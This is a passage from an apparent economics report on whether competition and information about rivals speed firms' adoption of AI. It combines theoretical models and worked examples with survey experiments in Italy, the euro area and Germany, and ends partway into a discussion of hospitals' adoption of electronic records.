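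Ding bases his case on China's limited adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. His argument resembles the complementary-investment explanation, applied to a whole country. A steelworks may have access to an excellent AI model but lack engineers who can connect it to the furnace, and its small suppliers may have no digital records. CSIS observes that Chinese firms use cloud computing relatively little, which supports part of Ding's argument. In Denmark, firms that relied on the cloud were more likely to use AI.

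In testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) limited his claim to long-run economic growth and said it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. He was still making the argument in *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, where he described a "diffusion marathon" in which countries gradually build AI into their economies over decades.

Official data on digital upgrades and robots weaken Ding's case as it applies to larger manufacturers, which have evidently invested a good deal in what AI needs. The data do little to weaken it for the rest of the economy, because the main figures omit most small firms, and a shortage of skills would probably hurt firms like regional suppliers and wholesalers most. Even in large factories, AI remains less common in production than in design or marketing, and Global Times names scattered uses and high deployment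 costs as obstacles to wide adoption. AI therefore seems to spread quickly among China's better-equipped factories, but how well it spreads elsewhere is unknown.

### Thin independent evidence

Independent data could settle more of this dispute, but they are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, a 2025 study of Chinese listed companies, infers each company's AI capabilities from what it discloses about its strategy, the AI specialists it recruits and the AI assets it owns. It argues that the gains from AI depend on how closely the technology of a company's industry is already integrated with AI. This may help explain why some industries benefit sooner, but listed companies are a small and unusual minority, and they have a reason to mention AI in their reports when the government is promoting it.

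*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites a study by Dahlke and colleagues that measured AI adoption in German-speaking countries without a survey, using a language model to analyze the text of more than 1.1 million websites. A similar study of Chinese firms would cover many that the ministry's figures leave out, but it would detect AI adoption only at firms that mention AI online.

There is even less evidence on whether the subsidies and pilot bases cause adoption. Participation counts are weak evidence because the firms most interested in AI are the most likely to apply. Beijing's scheme allows a better test because it pays suppliers only for clients above designated size, which for manufacturers means sales of at least 20 million yuan. Researchers could compare manufacturers just above and just below that threshold, before and after the scheme began. The two groups should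 be similar apart from the subsidy, but only the larger firms have to fill in the statistics bureau's form, so the comparison would need another source of data on both groups, such as software purchases or factory visits.

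## In theory, does competition speed adoption or slow it?

China's price wars gave car-parts makers a strong reason to cut costs and left them less money to do it with. Economists have studied that tension since the 1960s, mostly for inventions in general. In their models, competition can speed adoption or slow it, depending on how easily customers switch, how fast rivals copy and how far behind a firm already is. The first few examples below use the same hypothetical market, so their results can be compared.

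### Secure profits

A town buys 100 − p deliveries a day when the price is p dollars. Each delivery costs $40 to make, and AI route planning would cut that to $28. A haulier with no rivals maximizes its profit by charging $70, making 30 deliveries and earning $900 a day. With AI, it would charge $64, make 36 deliveries and earn $1,296. Because it was already earning $900, AI adds only $396 a day.

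If many hauliers compete, the price falls to the $40 cost and the town buys 60 deliveries. A haulier that alone had AI could undercut the others by a cent, win the whole town and earn nearly 60 × $12 = $720 a day, all of it new profit. A monopolist gains less because its new profit partly replaces profit it already earned, which is called the replacement effect. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) proved this for an inventor who licenses a cheaper method to a competitive industry and collects the $720 as royalties. The effect is proportionally largest for small improvements. As the saving approaches zero, the competitive gain approaches twice the monopolist's, because the town buys twice as many deliveries under competition.

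Arrow's theory implies that firms without rivals adopt later, especially when the saving is modest. He was referring to firms that outsiders cannot challenge, and he considered a firm whose lead lasts only until someone introduces a newer method closer to a competitive one. He also acknowledged that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefit of an invention to itself.

A second reason for secure firms to hold back applies directly to adoption, because they lose more profit if the switch interrupts their work. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2012) point out in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* that firms often have to cut output while they install something new. If switching to AI means losing 100 deliveries, the monopolist loses $30 on each, or $3,000. A competitive haulier only covers its costs on those deliveries, so it loses almost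 nothing. Factories that suffered real disruption when they took up AI would have lost more profit if their margins were high.

Both arguments assume that firms pursue profit. Explaining inertia takes a different argument, which *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) traces to a 1983 model by the economist Oliver Hart. Some managers care little about profit but a great deal about keeping the firm alive, because their jobs depend on it. Competition makes them cut costs they would otherwise ignore. In this account, an inert firm adopts AI only once closure starts to look possible. The effect disappears if managers care enough about money, since they would have cut the costs anyway.

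### When customers keep the gain

The $720 depends on customers leaving a haulier over one cent, but real customers have contracts, habits and favourite drivers. In the Cournot model, a common alternative, each firm decides how much to supply and the price then adjusts, so a firm with lower costs gains customers without taking the whole market. For the same town, this model gives the following results, in dollars a day before paying for the AI.

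| | One haulier | Two hauliers | Nine hauliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each before AI | 900 | 400 | 36 |
| Gain to the first adopter | 396 | 384 | 246 |
| Gain to the last adopter | – | 320 | 52 |
| Fall in price once all have adopted | 6 | 8 | 10.80 |

If AI saves $12 a delivery, a monopolist passes on half of the saving to customers, while nine competing firms pass on nine-tenths. Among competing firms, the last to adopt gains the least because its rivals have already pushed the price down and taken some of its sales. The monopolist has more to gain than the first of several rivals to adopt because it spreads the saving over more deliveries, which reverses Arrow's ranking.

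Suppose the AI costs $100 a day. The monopolist and both firms in the two-haulier town buy it, but where there are nine hauliers, only six do. Once those six have it, the price is about $38.30, so the other three can't cover their $40 cost and stop delivering. The remaining six each make about $6 a day after paying for the AI, compared with $36 before it existed.

Thin profits also make the purchase harder to finance, as in China's price wars. A bank could lend against future savings, but in a crowded market most of them will go to customers as lower prices.

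If this argument is right, a few firms in crowded industries will adopt AI early, and the slowest will adopt it late or shut down. The number of rivals can also change as AI spreads. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, expect large users of AI to gain market share at first and smaller adopters to win some of it back later.

### The inverted U

Aghion and colleagues combined the two effects by considering where a firm stands relative to its rival. In their model, each industry has two firms that are either level or one step apart. When they are apart, the leader earns all the profit and the laggard none. When they are level, each earns between nothing, if they undercut each other, and half the leader's profit, if they keep prices high together.

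Suppose the leader earns 100 and the laggard earns nothing. When level firms earn 50 each, pulling ahead and catching up are both worth 50. When level firms undercut each other and earn nothing, pulling ahead is worth 100 and catching up brings no immediate profit. Fiercer competition therefore pushes level firms to advance, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. It also discourages laggards from catching up, which they call the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

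The overall result depends on how many industries are level, and competition changes that too. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate and stay level for a long time, so more competition mostly spurs innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm in a level industry soon pulls ahead and laggards are slow to catch up, so more industries end up in the uneven state where competition discourages innovation. Total innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an inverted U.

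This table applies their equations to an invented case in which a leader earns 4% of its industry's sales and a laggard that makes no effort to catch up still copies it about once in ten years.

| Each level firm's profit, as a share of the leader's | Industries with level firms | Advances a year per 100 industries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (weak competition) | 45% | 22.2 |
| 20% | 34% | 23.1 |
| 0% (fierce competition) | 29% | 22.9 |

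The laggards in the bottom row still make some effort, because catching up gives them a chance to take the lead later. The curve bends only slightly here, and with other parameter values it doesn't bend at all, so innovation can rise with competition throughout or fall throughout.

The bend in the data was much sharper. Aghion and colleagues counted the patents of 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. They grouped the firms into 17 industries and measured competition by average profit margins. They estimated that patenting peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to that of the typical industry. By their estimates, an industry with margins of 10% produced about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with margins of 1% produced about 31% fewer.

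Successful inventors may weaken competition, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. To address this, the study used changes in competition caused by government decisions, such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the opening of the European single market, and found a similar curve. The curve was less certain when innovation was measured by research spending instead of patents, because far fewer firms reported their spending.

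They also found that the gap between an industry's most productive firm and the rest was wider where competition was stronger. They argue that firms trying to escape competition pull ahead faster than the weakest firms close, which outweighs the narrowing effect of those closures. If AI follows this pattern, more competition would speed up adoption by an industry's leaders and widen the gap between them and the slowest firms.

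Patents record inventions, though, and a firm that buys an AI subscription invents nothing. Its rivals can buy the same subscription next month, so it may not get far enough ahead to escape competition. The model partly accounts for this, because when copying is easy, firms stay level for longer and innovation peaks at a higher degree of competition. Competition is therefore more likely to spur a shop that uses standard AI tools than a factory whose rival has spent five years fitting AI to its own machines.

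### Getting in first

The earlier example of waiting did not include rivals. A system cost 100 and was equally likely to prove worth 180 or 60. Buying now was worth 20, and waiting a year to find out was worth about 36 at a 10% discount rate. Now suppose that if the system proves good, a firm that waited loses 40 to rivals. Waiting is then worth only 0.5 × (180 − 100 − 40) / 1.1, or about 18, so the firm buys at once.

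The threat has to be serious to have this effect. Waiting remains better unless the expected loss exceeds 36, so if rivals would take 40, they must be more than 90% likely to come. At even odds, waiting is still worth about 27. The review *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two versions of the threat, a steady cost of waiting and a sudden drop in profit when a rival arrives. Both favour earlier investment, but neither explains why the rival would invest. Explaining that requires a model in which the rival makes the same calculation.

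*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models in which it does. Suppose the profits in the earlier example of the two hauliers are in thousands of dollars a year. The AI system now has a one-off price of $3 million that falls by about 18% a year, and the cost of capital is 10% a year. The two firms could face any of three situations.

| | First firm adopts | Second firm adopts | Value of each firm |
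|---|---|---|---|
| Both fix their dates in advance | Year 4.3 | Year 5.2 | $4.43 million and $4.33 million |
| Each tries to be first | Year 0.8 | Year 5.2 | $3.94 million |
| Both hold back | Year 8.2 | Year 8.2 | $4.52 million |

The top row follows a 1981 model by Jennifer Reinganum. Each firm adopts when waiting another year would cost it more in lost profit than it would save on the system. The first adopter gains more, so it adopts earlier.

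*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) dropped the assumption that firms can commit to an adoption date. If one haulier plans to adopt first in year 4.3, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, and then the first does better by adopting earlier still. The process stops in year 0.8, when the system is so expensive that leading is worth no more than following. Each firm is then worth less than the $4 million it would have been worth without AI.

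They also showed that firms may avoid the race if being first brings little extra. If both hauliers wait, each gets $4.52 million, while adopting first would bring at most $4.43 million, so neither has a reason to do it. Identical hauliers could therefore adopt AI within a year or wait eight years, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In these models, rivalry makes the first firm adopt earlier but does not change when the second firm adopts, which is year 5.2 either way. Hoppe cites one study that fits this pattern. After one of two local newspapers in an American city had closed, the survivor was less likely to install offset printing presses in the mid-1960s, perhaps because it no longer had a rival to forestall.

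A rival can also give a firm a reason to wait. The value of 36 for waiting assumes that the firm finds out during the year whether the system works, which may happen only if another firm buys it. If the rival buys, waiting is worth 36 and buying 20. If the rival waits too, nobody learns anything, waiting is worth only 18, and buying is better. Each firm would therefore like the other to go first. Hoppe found that models tend to produce this kind of standoff when success is doubtful and a race to adopt when it is likely. On that reasoning, proven AI tools should set off races, while experimental ones should leave firms waiting for each other to buy.

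### Does one firm's adoption encourage the next?

Losing business to a rival with AI doesn't by itself give a firm more reason to adopt. In the two-haulier town, one firm's adoption cuts the other's profit from $400 to $256 a day, but it also cuts the other's gain from adopting from $384 to $320. When one firm's adoption reduces another's gain from adopting, their decisions are strategic substitutes. Lost business alone doesn't make them strategic complements, in which each firm's adoption makes adoption more attractive to the others.

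Customers' expectations can make an AI tool worth buying once rivals have it. Suppose a tool that answers enquiries within the hour saves a builder $20,000 a year but costs $30,000 a year. No builder would want to be the only one to buy it. Once every rival replies within the hour, though, a builder who takes three days loses $25,000 of profit a year. Buying the tool would win that back, so it is now worth 20,000 + 25,000 − 30,000 = $15,000 a year. Suppliers and trained staff can have a similar effect, since both are easier to find once many firms in a trade use AI.

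Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, analyzed what happens when choices are complements. Their central quantity is the reaction slope s, here the number of points by which a firm's own adoption rises when it expects its rivals' adoption to rise by one point. If a subsidy raises an industry's adoption rate by 1 point and s is 0.5, firms respond by adding half a point, then respond to that half point by adding a quarter, and so on. The total increase T equals the original point plus the response to the total, so T = 1 + s × T, which gives T = 1 / (1 − s), or 2 points in this example.

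| Reaction slope | Final rise from a 1-point push |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 points |
| 0 | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 2 points |
| 0.75 | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 10 points |

When the slope is steep, a small push has a large effect, but that effect takes time to build. With a slope of 0.9, the first three rounds produce only 2.7 of the 10 points, and a round may last as long as a firm's budget cycle. The formula also assumes that firms notice what their rivals do and that the slope is the same at every adoption rate.

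When the slope reaches 1 or more over some range, an industry can settle at more than one adoption rate. Suppose builders' losses grow in proportion to the share of rivals who reply within the hour, so that the tool is worth buying once 40% of rivals have it. Below that share builders drop the tool, and above it they all buy it, so adoption ends up at 0% or 100%. A trade stuck at 0% could look inert even though every builder in it is making the right choice.

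Cooper and John mostly studied cases where everyone prefers the more active outcome. The builders prefer the less active one, because each is $10,000 a year worse off when all of them have the tool than when none do, and only the customers are better served. A trade association might therefore have little reason to push adoption among its members past 40%.

### Fear of falling behind, or news that it works

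A firm that follows its rivals in adopting AI may fear losing customers to them, or it may take their adoption as evidence that AI pays. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) and *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) call these the competition motive and the learning motive. Both make a firm more likely to adopt AI when its rivals do, so a survey that finds firms following each other can't show which motive is responsible.

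A perfect monopolist can learn from firms elsewhere but has no rival to fear, so any response it makes to their adoption must come from learning. Fear of rivals should be weaker where a few firms hold most of the market, and stronger when the firms adopting AI sell to the same customers.

Distance is a poorer test because both motives predict a stronger response to domestic firms than to foreign ones. In the model by Baumann and colleagues, a firm weighs its own view of the technology against what it expects domestic and foreign firms to invest. If it puts a weight of 0.5 on other firms, with a fifth of that on foreign ones, it raises its investment by 4 points when domestic investment rises by 10 points, and by 1 point when foreign investment rises by the same amount. Domestic firms are closer rivals, but they also work under similar laws and with similar customers, so their choices are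 better evidence of whether AI would be profitable at home.

Their model also assumes that rivals' investment never discourages a firm from investing. It can, as in the two-haulier town, so whether the competition motive makes firms' investments complements at all is an empirical question.

The two motives should also differ over time. Once everybody in a trade knows that AI invoicing works, another adopter teaches them nothing and the learning motive fades. The fear of losing customers remains as long as laggards are losing them. Learning from other firms can also mislead. If the first three wholesalers in a region bought a poor system because a salesman was persuasive, a fourth that copies them is mistaking their purchases for evidence that the system works.

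### Markets sheltered from pressure

Some lagging industries are built in a way that leaves little room for pressure from rivals.

Many markets are local, even within the European single market, where firms may sell anywhere. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to transport costs, delivery times, language, after-sales service and trust in familiar suppliers. A plumber in Porto loses no customers to a plumber in Munich who uses AI. Two plumbers in the same town may compete fiercely, but neither feels pressure to adopt AI until the other does, so the pressure has to start separately in each town.

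Licensing limits who may compete in a profession. Where an official schedule also fixes the fees, as it does for many German tax services, AI is worth more to firms that want it, but other firms face little pressure to adopt it.

Regulated utilities, such as water and electricity networks, often have no rivals, and a regulator sets their prices from their costs. Their reason to adopt AI therefore depends on how long they can keep the savings before prices are reset. Suppose AI costs a water company $5 million and saves $2 million a year. If the regulator resets prices every year, the company keeps one year's saving and loses $3 million. If it resets them every five years, the company can keep $10 million and gain $5 million. Hoppe also reports a 1992 model by Michael Riordan in which regulating prices and entry can slow adoption by making it less worthwhile to race to be first.

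Publicly funded hospitals rarely lose patients to a hospital with better software, and many have fixed budgets. A hospital that saves $300,000 of staff time may treat more people without receiving more money, or the government may cut its budget by that amount the next year. The pressure to adopt AI therefore has to come from waiting lists, staff shortages or ministers.

Shelter from competition weakens the fear of falling behind and removes the threat of closure that would eventually push a passive manager to act. It leaves the motive to learn from others intact and may even strengthen it, since a hospital loses nothing by showing a hospital in the next city how it uses AI, while a haulier that has found a good use for AI has reason to keep it secret.

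## Do firms adopt AI when their rivals do?

A firm can fear falling behind its rivals, or learn from them, only if it knows what they are doing. The order in which firms adopt AI doesn't show whether fear or learning played a part. Two hauliers in the same town may buy route-planning software in the same month because fuel prices rose, or because one salesman visited both. Economists avoid this problem with an information experiment, a survey that gives randomly chosen firms a true fact and compares their later answers with those of the rest. Because the firms are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the fact.

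Researchers have run three such experiments on AI and rivals. Cullen and colleagues worked with the Bank of Italy, Baumann and colleagues worked with the European Central Bank, and Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025) used a large survey of German firms.

| | Italy | Twelve euro area countries | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February to May 2025 | Late 2025 | June 2024 |
| Firms | About 3,080, all with 20 or more workers | 3,316, more than half with fewer than 15 workers | About 6,000 planned |
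| Fact that some firms received | Share of similar firms that used AI or robots, or planned to by the end of 2024 | Share of similar firms that had invested in AI by June 2025, at home and in Germany, France and Italy | Share of firms in the industry that used AI, or studies showing productivity gains from generative AI |
| Main outcome | Plans to use AI and robots by 2027 | Share of investment planned for AI over the next 12 months | AI use a year later |

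In the Italian and euro area experiments, "similar" meant the same broad sector and size class, and half of the firms received the fact.

### What firms think their rivals are doing

The Bank of Italy first asked firms what share of companies in their sector and of their size used AI or robots. Among the firms that were never shown the actual share, 93% guessed too low by at least 2.5 points, 5% guessed too high by at least 2.5 points, and 2% were within 2.5 points. The average guess was 24.6 points too low. Cullen and colleagues excluded the other half of firms, which were shown the actual share, because most firms could go back and change their first guess after reading it, and some evidently did.

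The uninformed firms expected only 19.3% of their rivals to use AI or robots by 2027. Yet about 28% of the firms in the survey already used AI, and 52% of the uninformed group planned to use generative AI themselves by 2027. Firms seem to think they adopt much faster than their rivals, who are on average similar to them. Managers know their own firm's plans but can rarely see whether a competitor uses AI for internal tasks such as checking invoices.

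Some of the 24.6-point gap may not be a mistake. The national figure counted firms that only planned to adopt by the end of 2024, and some of them probably adopted later or not at all. A builder asked about similar firms may also think of the five rivals who bid for the same jobs, and their adoption rate may be below the national figure. Cullen's team considered errors in the survey measures too small to explain the gap.

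Firms in the euro area experiment also guessed too low, though by less. On average, they thought about 16% of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI. Baumann and colleagues put this at 14 points below the true rate. The firms' guesses for Germany, France and Italy were 7 points too low. In a summary for general readers, Baumann and colleagues give the gap as more than 20 points, but the true rates averaged about 28% across the countries, which fits the smaller figures.

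Firms' guesses also hardly varied with actual adoption. The share of firms that had invested in AI ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, while the average guess was between roughly 12% and 22% in every country. Firms in all twelve countries believed that Germany, France and Italy were ahead of their own country, but those three averaged 25%, and six of the twelve countries were above that.

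Firms' beliefs about their rivals' AI use go out of date quickly when the technology spreads fast. In Italy, the share of firms using AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Some firms also keep their use of AI quiet to protect an advantage. Cullen and colleagues cite research in which such news travels between firms through board members and business owners who know each other, so a family firm outside these circles may hear it late.

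### What the facts changed

In Italy, seeing the fact raised the share of rivals that firms expected to be using AI or robots by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. It also raised the share of firms planning to use robots themselves by 6.7 points, from 37.6% to 44.3%. Among firms that had underestimated their rivals most, the increase was 11.2 points. The two halves of the sample had reported the same use of robots before the fact appeared, so earlier use does not explain the difference in their plans.

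Firms moved their beliefs only part of the way toward the figure they read. Cullen's team estimated that the average firm gave the new figure a weight of 0.26 and its old belief a weight of 0.74. A firm that believed 10% of its rivals used these technologies, and then learned that 40% did, would raise its estimate to 0.26 × 40% + 0.74 × 10%, or about 18%. Firms also expected adoption to grow, and each extra point in their estimate of current use raised their forecast for 2027 by about 1.5 points. That firm's forecast for 2027 would rise by about 11 points.

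For each percentage point by which a firm had underestimated its rivals' adoption, learning the true figure raised its forecast of their adoption by 0.34 points and its chance of planning to use robots by 0.24 points. The reaction slope is the second change divided by the first, or about 0.7 (the published estimate is 0.704). So when a firm expects one more percentage point of its rivals to adopt, its own chance of planning to use robots rises by about 0.7 points.

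The fact hardly changed firms' plans to use AI. It raised plans to use predictive AI by 2.1 points and lowered plans to use generative AI by 0.2, and both changes could easily be due to chance. It may still have had an effect, because the margins of error allow rises of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI. The upper limit for predictive AI is larger than the rise for robots.

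Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI plans had less room to grow because they were already common, and that firms are wary of copying rivals who are only experimenting. Most Italian firms with robots used them extensively, while most firms with AI were trying it out. The wording may have mattered too, because the figure firms were given combined AI and robots, and a metalworking firm reading it may well think of robots.

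The euro area experiment tested information about AI alone, and that information raised the share of investment firms planned to spend on AI. Interviewers told half of the senior executives what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. These executives planned to spend 10.13% of their firm's investment over the next year on AI, compared with 8.33% among the rest.

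Because firms had misjudged their own country and the three large ones by different amounts, Baumann and colleagues could estimate the two effects separately. For each extra percentage point in the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI, the planned AI share of its own investment rose by 0.570 points. For foreign rivals, it fell by 0.224 points, but that estimate is not reliably different from zero. Learning the facts had raised firms' expectations by 4.3 points for domestic rivals and 3.3 for foreign ones, so the two estimates together predict a rise in the planned AI share of 4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224, or about 1.7 points. The actual rise was 1.8 points.

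The researchers chose Germany, France and Italy because foreign rivals there seemed most likely to have an influence. The result suggests that German wholesalers' use of AI is unlikely to lead a Greek wholesaler to adopt it, even though both trade in the same single market. The test was imperfect because the domestic and foreign figures apparently overlapped for firms in Germany, France or Italy.

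The Italian and euro area findings on AI conflict less than they seem to. The Italian researchers asked whether a firm would use AI at all, and the euro area researchers asked how much it would spend. Among euro area firms that received no news about rivals, 78% already planned to spend something on AI. The news had no clear effect on whether a firm planned to spend anything, which matches the Italian result. It seems to have led already interested firms to plan more spending. There is less evidence that it persuaded uninterested firms, which matter most in lagging industries.

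### From plans to purchases

Plans are easy to change, and a manager who has just read that rivals are ahead may give a more ambitious answer to avoid looking backward. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because the same people would then have raised their AI plans too. The euro area experiment provides stronger evidence against this explanation. Firms that had overestimated their domestic rivals planned to spend less on AI after hearing the true figure, which is hard to explain as a wish to look modern.

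Firms that sincerely plan to invest may still not do so, because the money runs out or the supplier quotes twice the expected price. Euro area firms' plans to spend 8% to 10% of their investment on AI alone look ambitious next to the Italian firms' 2024 spending, which averaged 6.8% for AI and robots together, although the two groups of firms differ. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registered plan for the Italian study, includes asking some of the firms again a year later. The researchers also hope to use customs and tax records to check whether firms that received the fact bought from companies that sell robots.

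The German experiment is the only one of the three with results on what firms did afterwards. Its plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2024), was for a computer to divide about 6,000 firms in industry, services, trade and construction into three equal groups. One group received no information, the second read about recent studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and the third learned how many firms in its industry had reported using AI a year earlier.

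Firms that received either kind of information became more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity. A year later they were more likely to be using AI, but only where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This suggests that information about AI can change behaviour when it reaches someone who can act on it. In other firms, the respondent may never have passed it on, or a superior may have been sceptical.

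Menkhoff did not assign authority at random, however. Respondents with a lot of authority are often owners of small firms, who can also decide faster and have fewer old systems to replace. Optimism also rose among firms that had already thought highly of AI, and firms did not become more certain of their views. The survey may therefore have worked partly by reminding firms to think about AI.

The respondents' authority could also help explain the weak Italian results for AI. Only 53% of Italian firms said a manager, or someone working closely with one, had helped complete the questionnaire, whereas the euro-area respondents were senior executives.

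Both the Italian and the euro area teams suggest that governments could tell firms how many of their rivals use AI, since this costs much less than subsidies. The information would have to reach owners and managers, and would work best in trades where AI use is much more common than firms think. In an industry where few firms use AI, an accurate figure gives a firm little reason to adopt it quickly. News about AI can also discourage adoption, as Merritt and colleagues found when they showed managers a video about job losses.

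### How far a push could spread

If firms follow each other, a subsidy that persuades a few to adopt will lead others to adopt too. When the subsidy directly raises adoption by one point, the formula from the previous section gives a final rise of 1 / (1 − s) points, where s is the reaction slope. At the Italian slope of 0.704, robot adoption would rise by about 3.4 points.

This number is very uncertain. The slope has a standard error of 0.201, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to about 1.1. A slope of 0.31 gives a multiplier of about 1.4. The formula doesn't work for slopes above 1, because each round of copying would be larger than the one before.

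The Italian estimate also uses mismatched measures, linking a firm's plans for robots to the share of rivals using robots or AI. If half of the firms that buy robots because of a subsidy already use AI, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of firms using robots would add only half a point to the combined share. The slope that matters for robots would then be 0.352, and the multiplier would fall to 1.5.

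Firms also have to notice what their rivals do. The researchers told them in the experiment, but without that information 93% of firms had underestimated their rivals' adoption. If firms noticed only half of each change in rivals' adoption, the slope in this example would halve again, to 0.176, and the multiplier would be about 1.2. Publishing adoption figures might therefore increase a subsidy's effect on adoption.

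The formula does not work for the euro area result because it requires the output of one round of copying to measure the same thing as the input to the next. The slope of 0.570 instead links the share of rivals that invest in AI at all with the share of a firm's budget that goes to AI.

### Fear or learning?

The German price data give the clearest sign of rivalry. After learning how many firms in their industry used AI, firms that already used it cut their prices. A firm that thought few rivals used AI might hope to keep its savings as profit, but once it learns that many have the same savings, it can expect them to undercut it. Learning only that AI is useful would not give it a reason to charge less.

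Firms that did not yet use AI instead became more optimistic about their own business when they heard that their rivals were ahead. This fits learning better than fear of rivals, which should have made them gloomier. They may have taken their rivals' adoption as a sign that AI is profitable and expected to benefit from it themselves. Menkhoff's experiment therefore gives some support to both motives, but at different kinds of firm.

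The Italian and euro area teams also tested for the fear of losing customers by checking whether slopes were steeper where firms face more competition. They measured concentration with a standard index that adds up the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. A market with ten equal firms scores 0.10, and one with two equal firms scores 0.50.

| Firms compared | Italy: plans for robots | Euro area: AI share of investment |
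|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated market / more concentrated | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.80* / 0.42 |
| Smaller firm / larger firm | 0.93 / 0.36 | 0.84* / 0.43 |
| Lower markup / higher markup | 0.49 / 0.70 | no figure |
| Product sold locally / product traded widely | no figure | 0.68 / 0.47* |
| Fewer exports / more exports | no figure | 0.71* / 0.49 |

In each pair, the first group should feel more pressure from domestic rivals. All the euro area comparisons fit that prediction, but the Italian results for concentration and markups go the other way. The starred figures are unreliable because a slope is the change in plans divided by the change in beliefs, and in those groups the facts changed beliefs too weakly or irregularly for this division to work well. None of the Italian differences is statistically significant, so the two studies may disagree only by chance.

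Concentration is also a crude measure of pressure. Cullen and colleagues measured it across eleven broad sectors, but a town with two builders is a concentrated market even if the country has thousands. Two firms that share a market may also watch each other more closely than a hundred small ones do. The researchers think the response in concentrated Italian markets suggests that firms were at least partly learning, but it doesn't rule out fear.

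The slope was steeper for smaller firms in both studies, and in the euro area it was also steeper for firms that sell locally. If those patterns are real, adoption by local rivals could strongly influence firms in trades such as building, repairs and catering, where most firms are small and customers live nearby.

Suppliers offer a better test of learning, because a firm doesn't lose customers to its own suppliers. Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano, in *Technology Spillovers, Diffusion and Rivalry in Firm Networks*, used Turkish tax records that show which firms buy from which. After a supplier adopted advanced technology, its customers became more productive and more likely to adopt it themselves than firms without that connection. Adoption therefore spread between firms that weren't rivals, perhaps because customers learned from the supplier or because cheaper and better parts left them with more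 money to invest.

Competition doesn't always make firms act. Cullen's team cites a 2025 experiment in Ethiopia by Abebe and colleagues, who tested whether competition affects firms' investment in management training. The firms did not feel threatened by their competitors.

### Does tougher competition raise adoption?

The information experiments changed what firms believed about their rivals but not how much competition they faced. Researchers can test the effect of competition itself using import competition from China, because it rose suddenly and hit some industries much harder than others.

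Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. Simply comparing firms that faced more and less Chinese competition could mislead, since Chinese exporters may do best in industries where European firms are already failing. They therefore used the quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, which Europe removed in stages after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Some products had tight quotas and others had none, for reasons that went back decades, so the sudden rise in competition had little to do with how modern each European firm was.

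European firms that faced more Chinese competition modernised faster. When China's share of imports in an industry rose by 10 percentage points over five years, surviving firms had about 3.6% more computers per worker and about 3.2% more patents. Chinese imports accounted for an estimated 14% of the improvement in European technology between 2000 and 2007. Roughly half of that came from firms upgrading, and the rest from workers moving to firms that were already more advanced. Competition from rich countries had no significant effect on innovation.

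Bloom and Van Reenen, with Paul Romer and Stephen Terry, later proposed a possible reason, which resembles the argument about switching costs in the previous section. A clothing factory that loses its orders for plain shirts still has its designers, mechanics and machines. It gives up little profit by moving them to a new product or system, because they have less profitable work to interrupt.

*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (David Autor and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about the United States. American manufacturers that faced more Chinese competition sold less, earned less, spent less on research and produced fewer patents. Patents fell more among firms that were less profitable to begin with. These firms resemble the discouraged laggards in the model by Aghion and colleagues, but they may simply have had less to invest as their profits shrank.

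One proposed way to reconcile the two studies is the inverted U. If European firms began with weaker competition, more competition could have spurred them to innovate, while American firms may already have been past the peak. This is plausible because European suppliers in energy, transport and business services still face rules that limit competition. But the European result for patents is in dispute. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau (2021) re-examined it and found that it depended on how the original study had handled the patent counts.

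The result for computers is more relevant to AI than the one for patents, because most firms will buy AI rather than invent it. Autor and colleagues studied research spending and patents, so their findings don't show whether American firms under pressure also bought fewer computers. The European evidence therefore supports the idea that competition can speed the adoption of ready-made technology. The effect was modest, accounting for about 14% of the improvement. The evidence also comes from firms that make goods that can be imported. Builders, hauliers and clinics sell services that can't be shipped in from abroad, so they have not faced a shock of this kind.

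### Hospitals and web links

Hospitals rarely face much competition from abroad, but one hospital's adoption can still influence another's. Lin (2023) studied how American hospitals adopted electronic medical records between 2006 and 2009 in *Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* This influence was again hard to isolate because hospitals in the same area share conditions, such as rich patients or a state subsidy, that could lead all of them to adopt.

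Lin's solution was to use hospital chains that operate in several places. Suppose an independent hospital in Ohio competes with one that belongs to a chain, and the chain's hospitals in Texas have their own reasons to go digital. Those reasons may lead the chain to install the same system in Ohio, but they have nothing to do with the independent hospital. If the independent hospital then becomes more likely to adopt, the cause is probably its rival's decision.

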